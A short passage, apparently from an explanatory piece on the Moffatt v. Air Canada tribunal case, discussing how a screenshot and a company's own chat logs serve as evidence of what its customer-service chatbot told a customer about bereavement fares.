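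Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an airline employee had admitted that the reply contained "misleading words". A customer without a screenshot is in a weaker position, though the company may still have the transcript. Rivers held it against Air Canada that the airline gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, although it was best placed to do so. By the same reasoning, a company that keeps its chat logs should look up Monday's conversation before telling a customer that its assistant made no promise.
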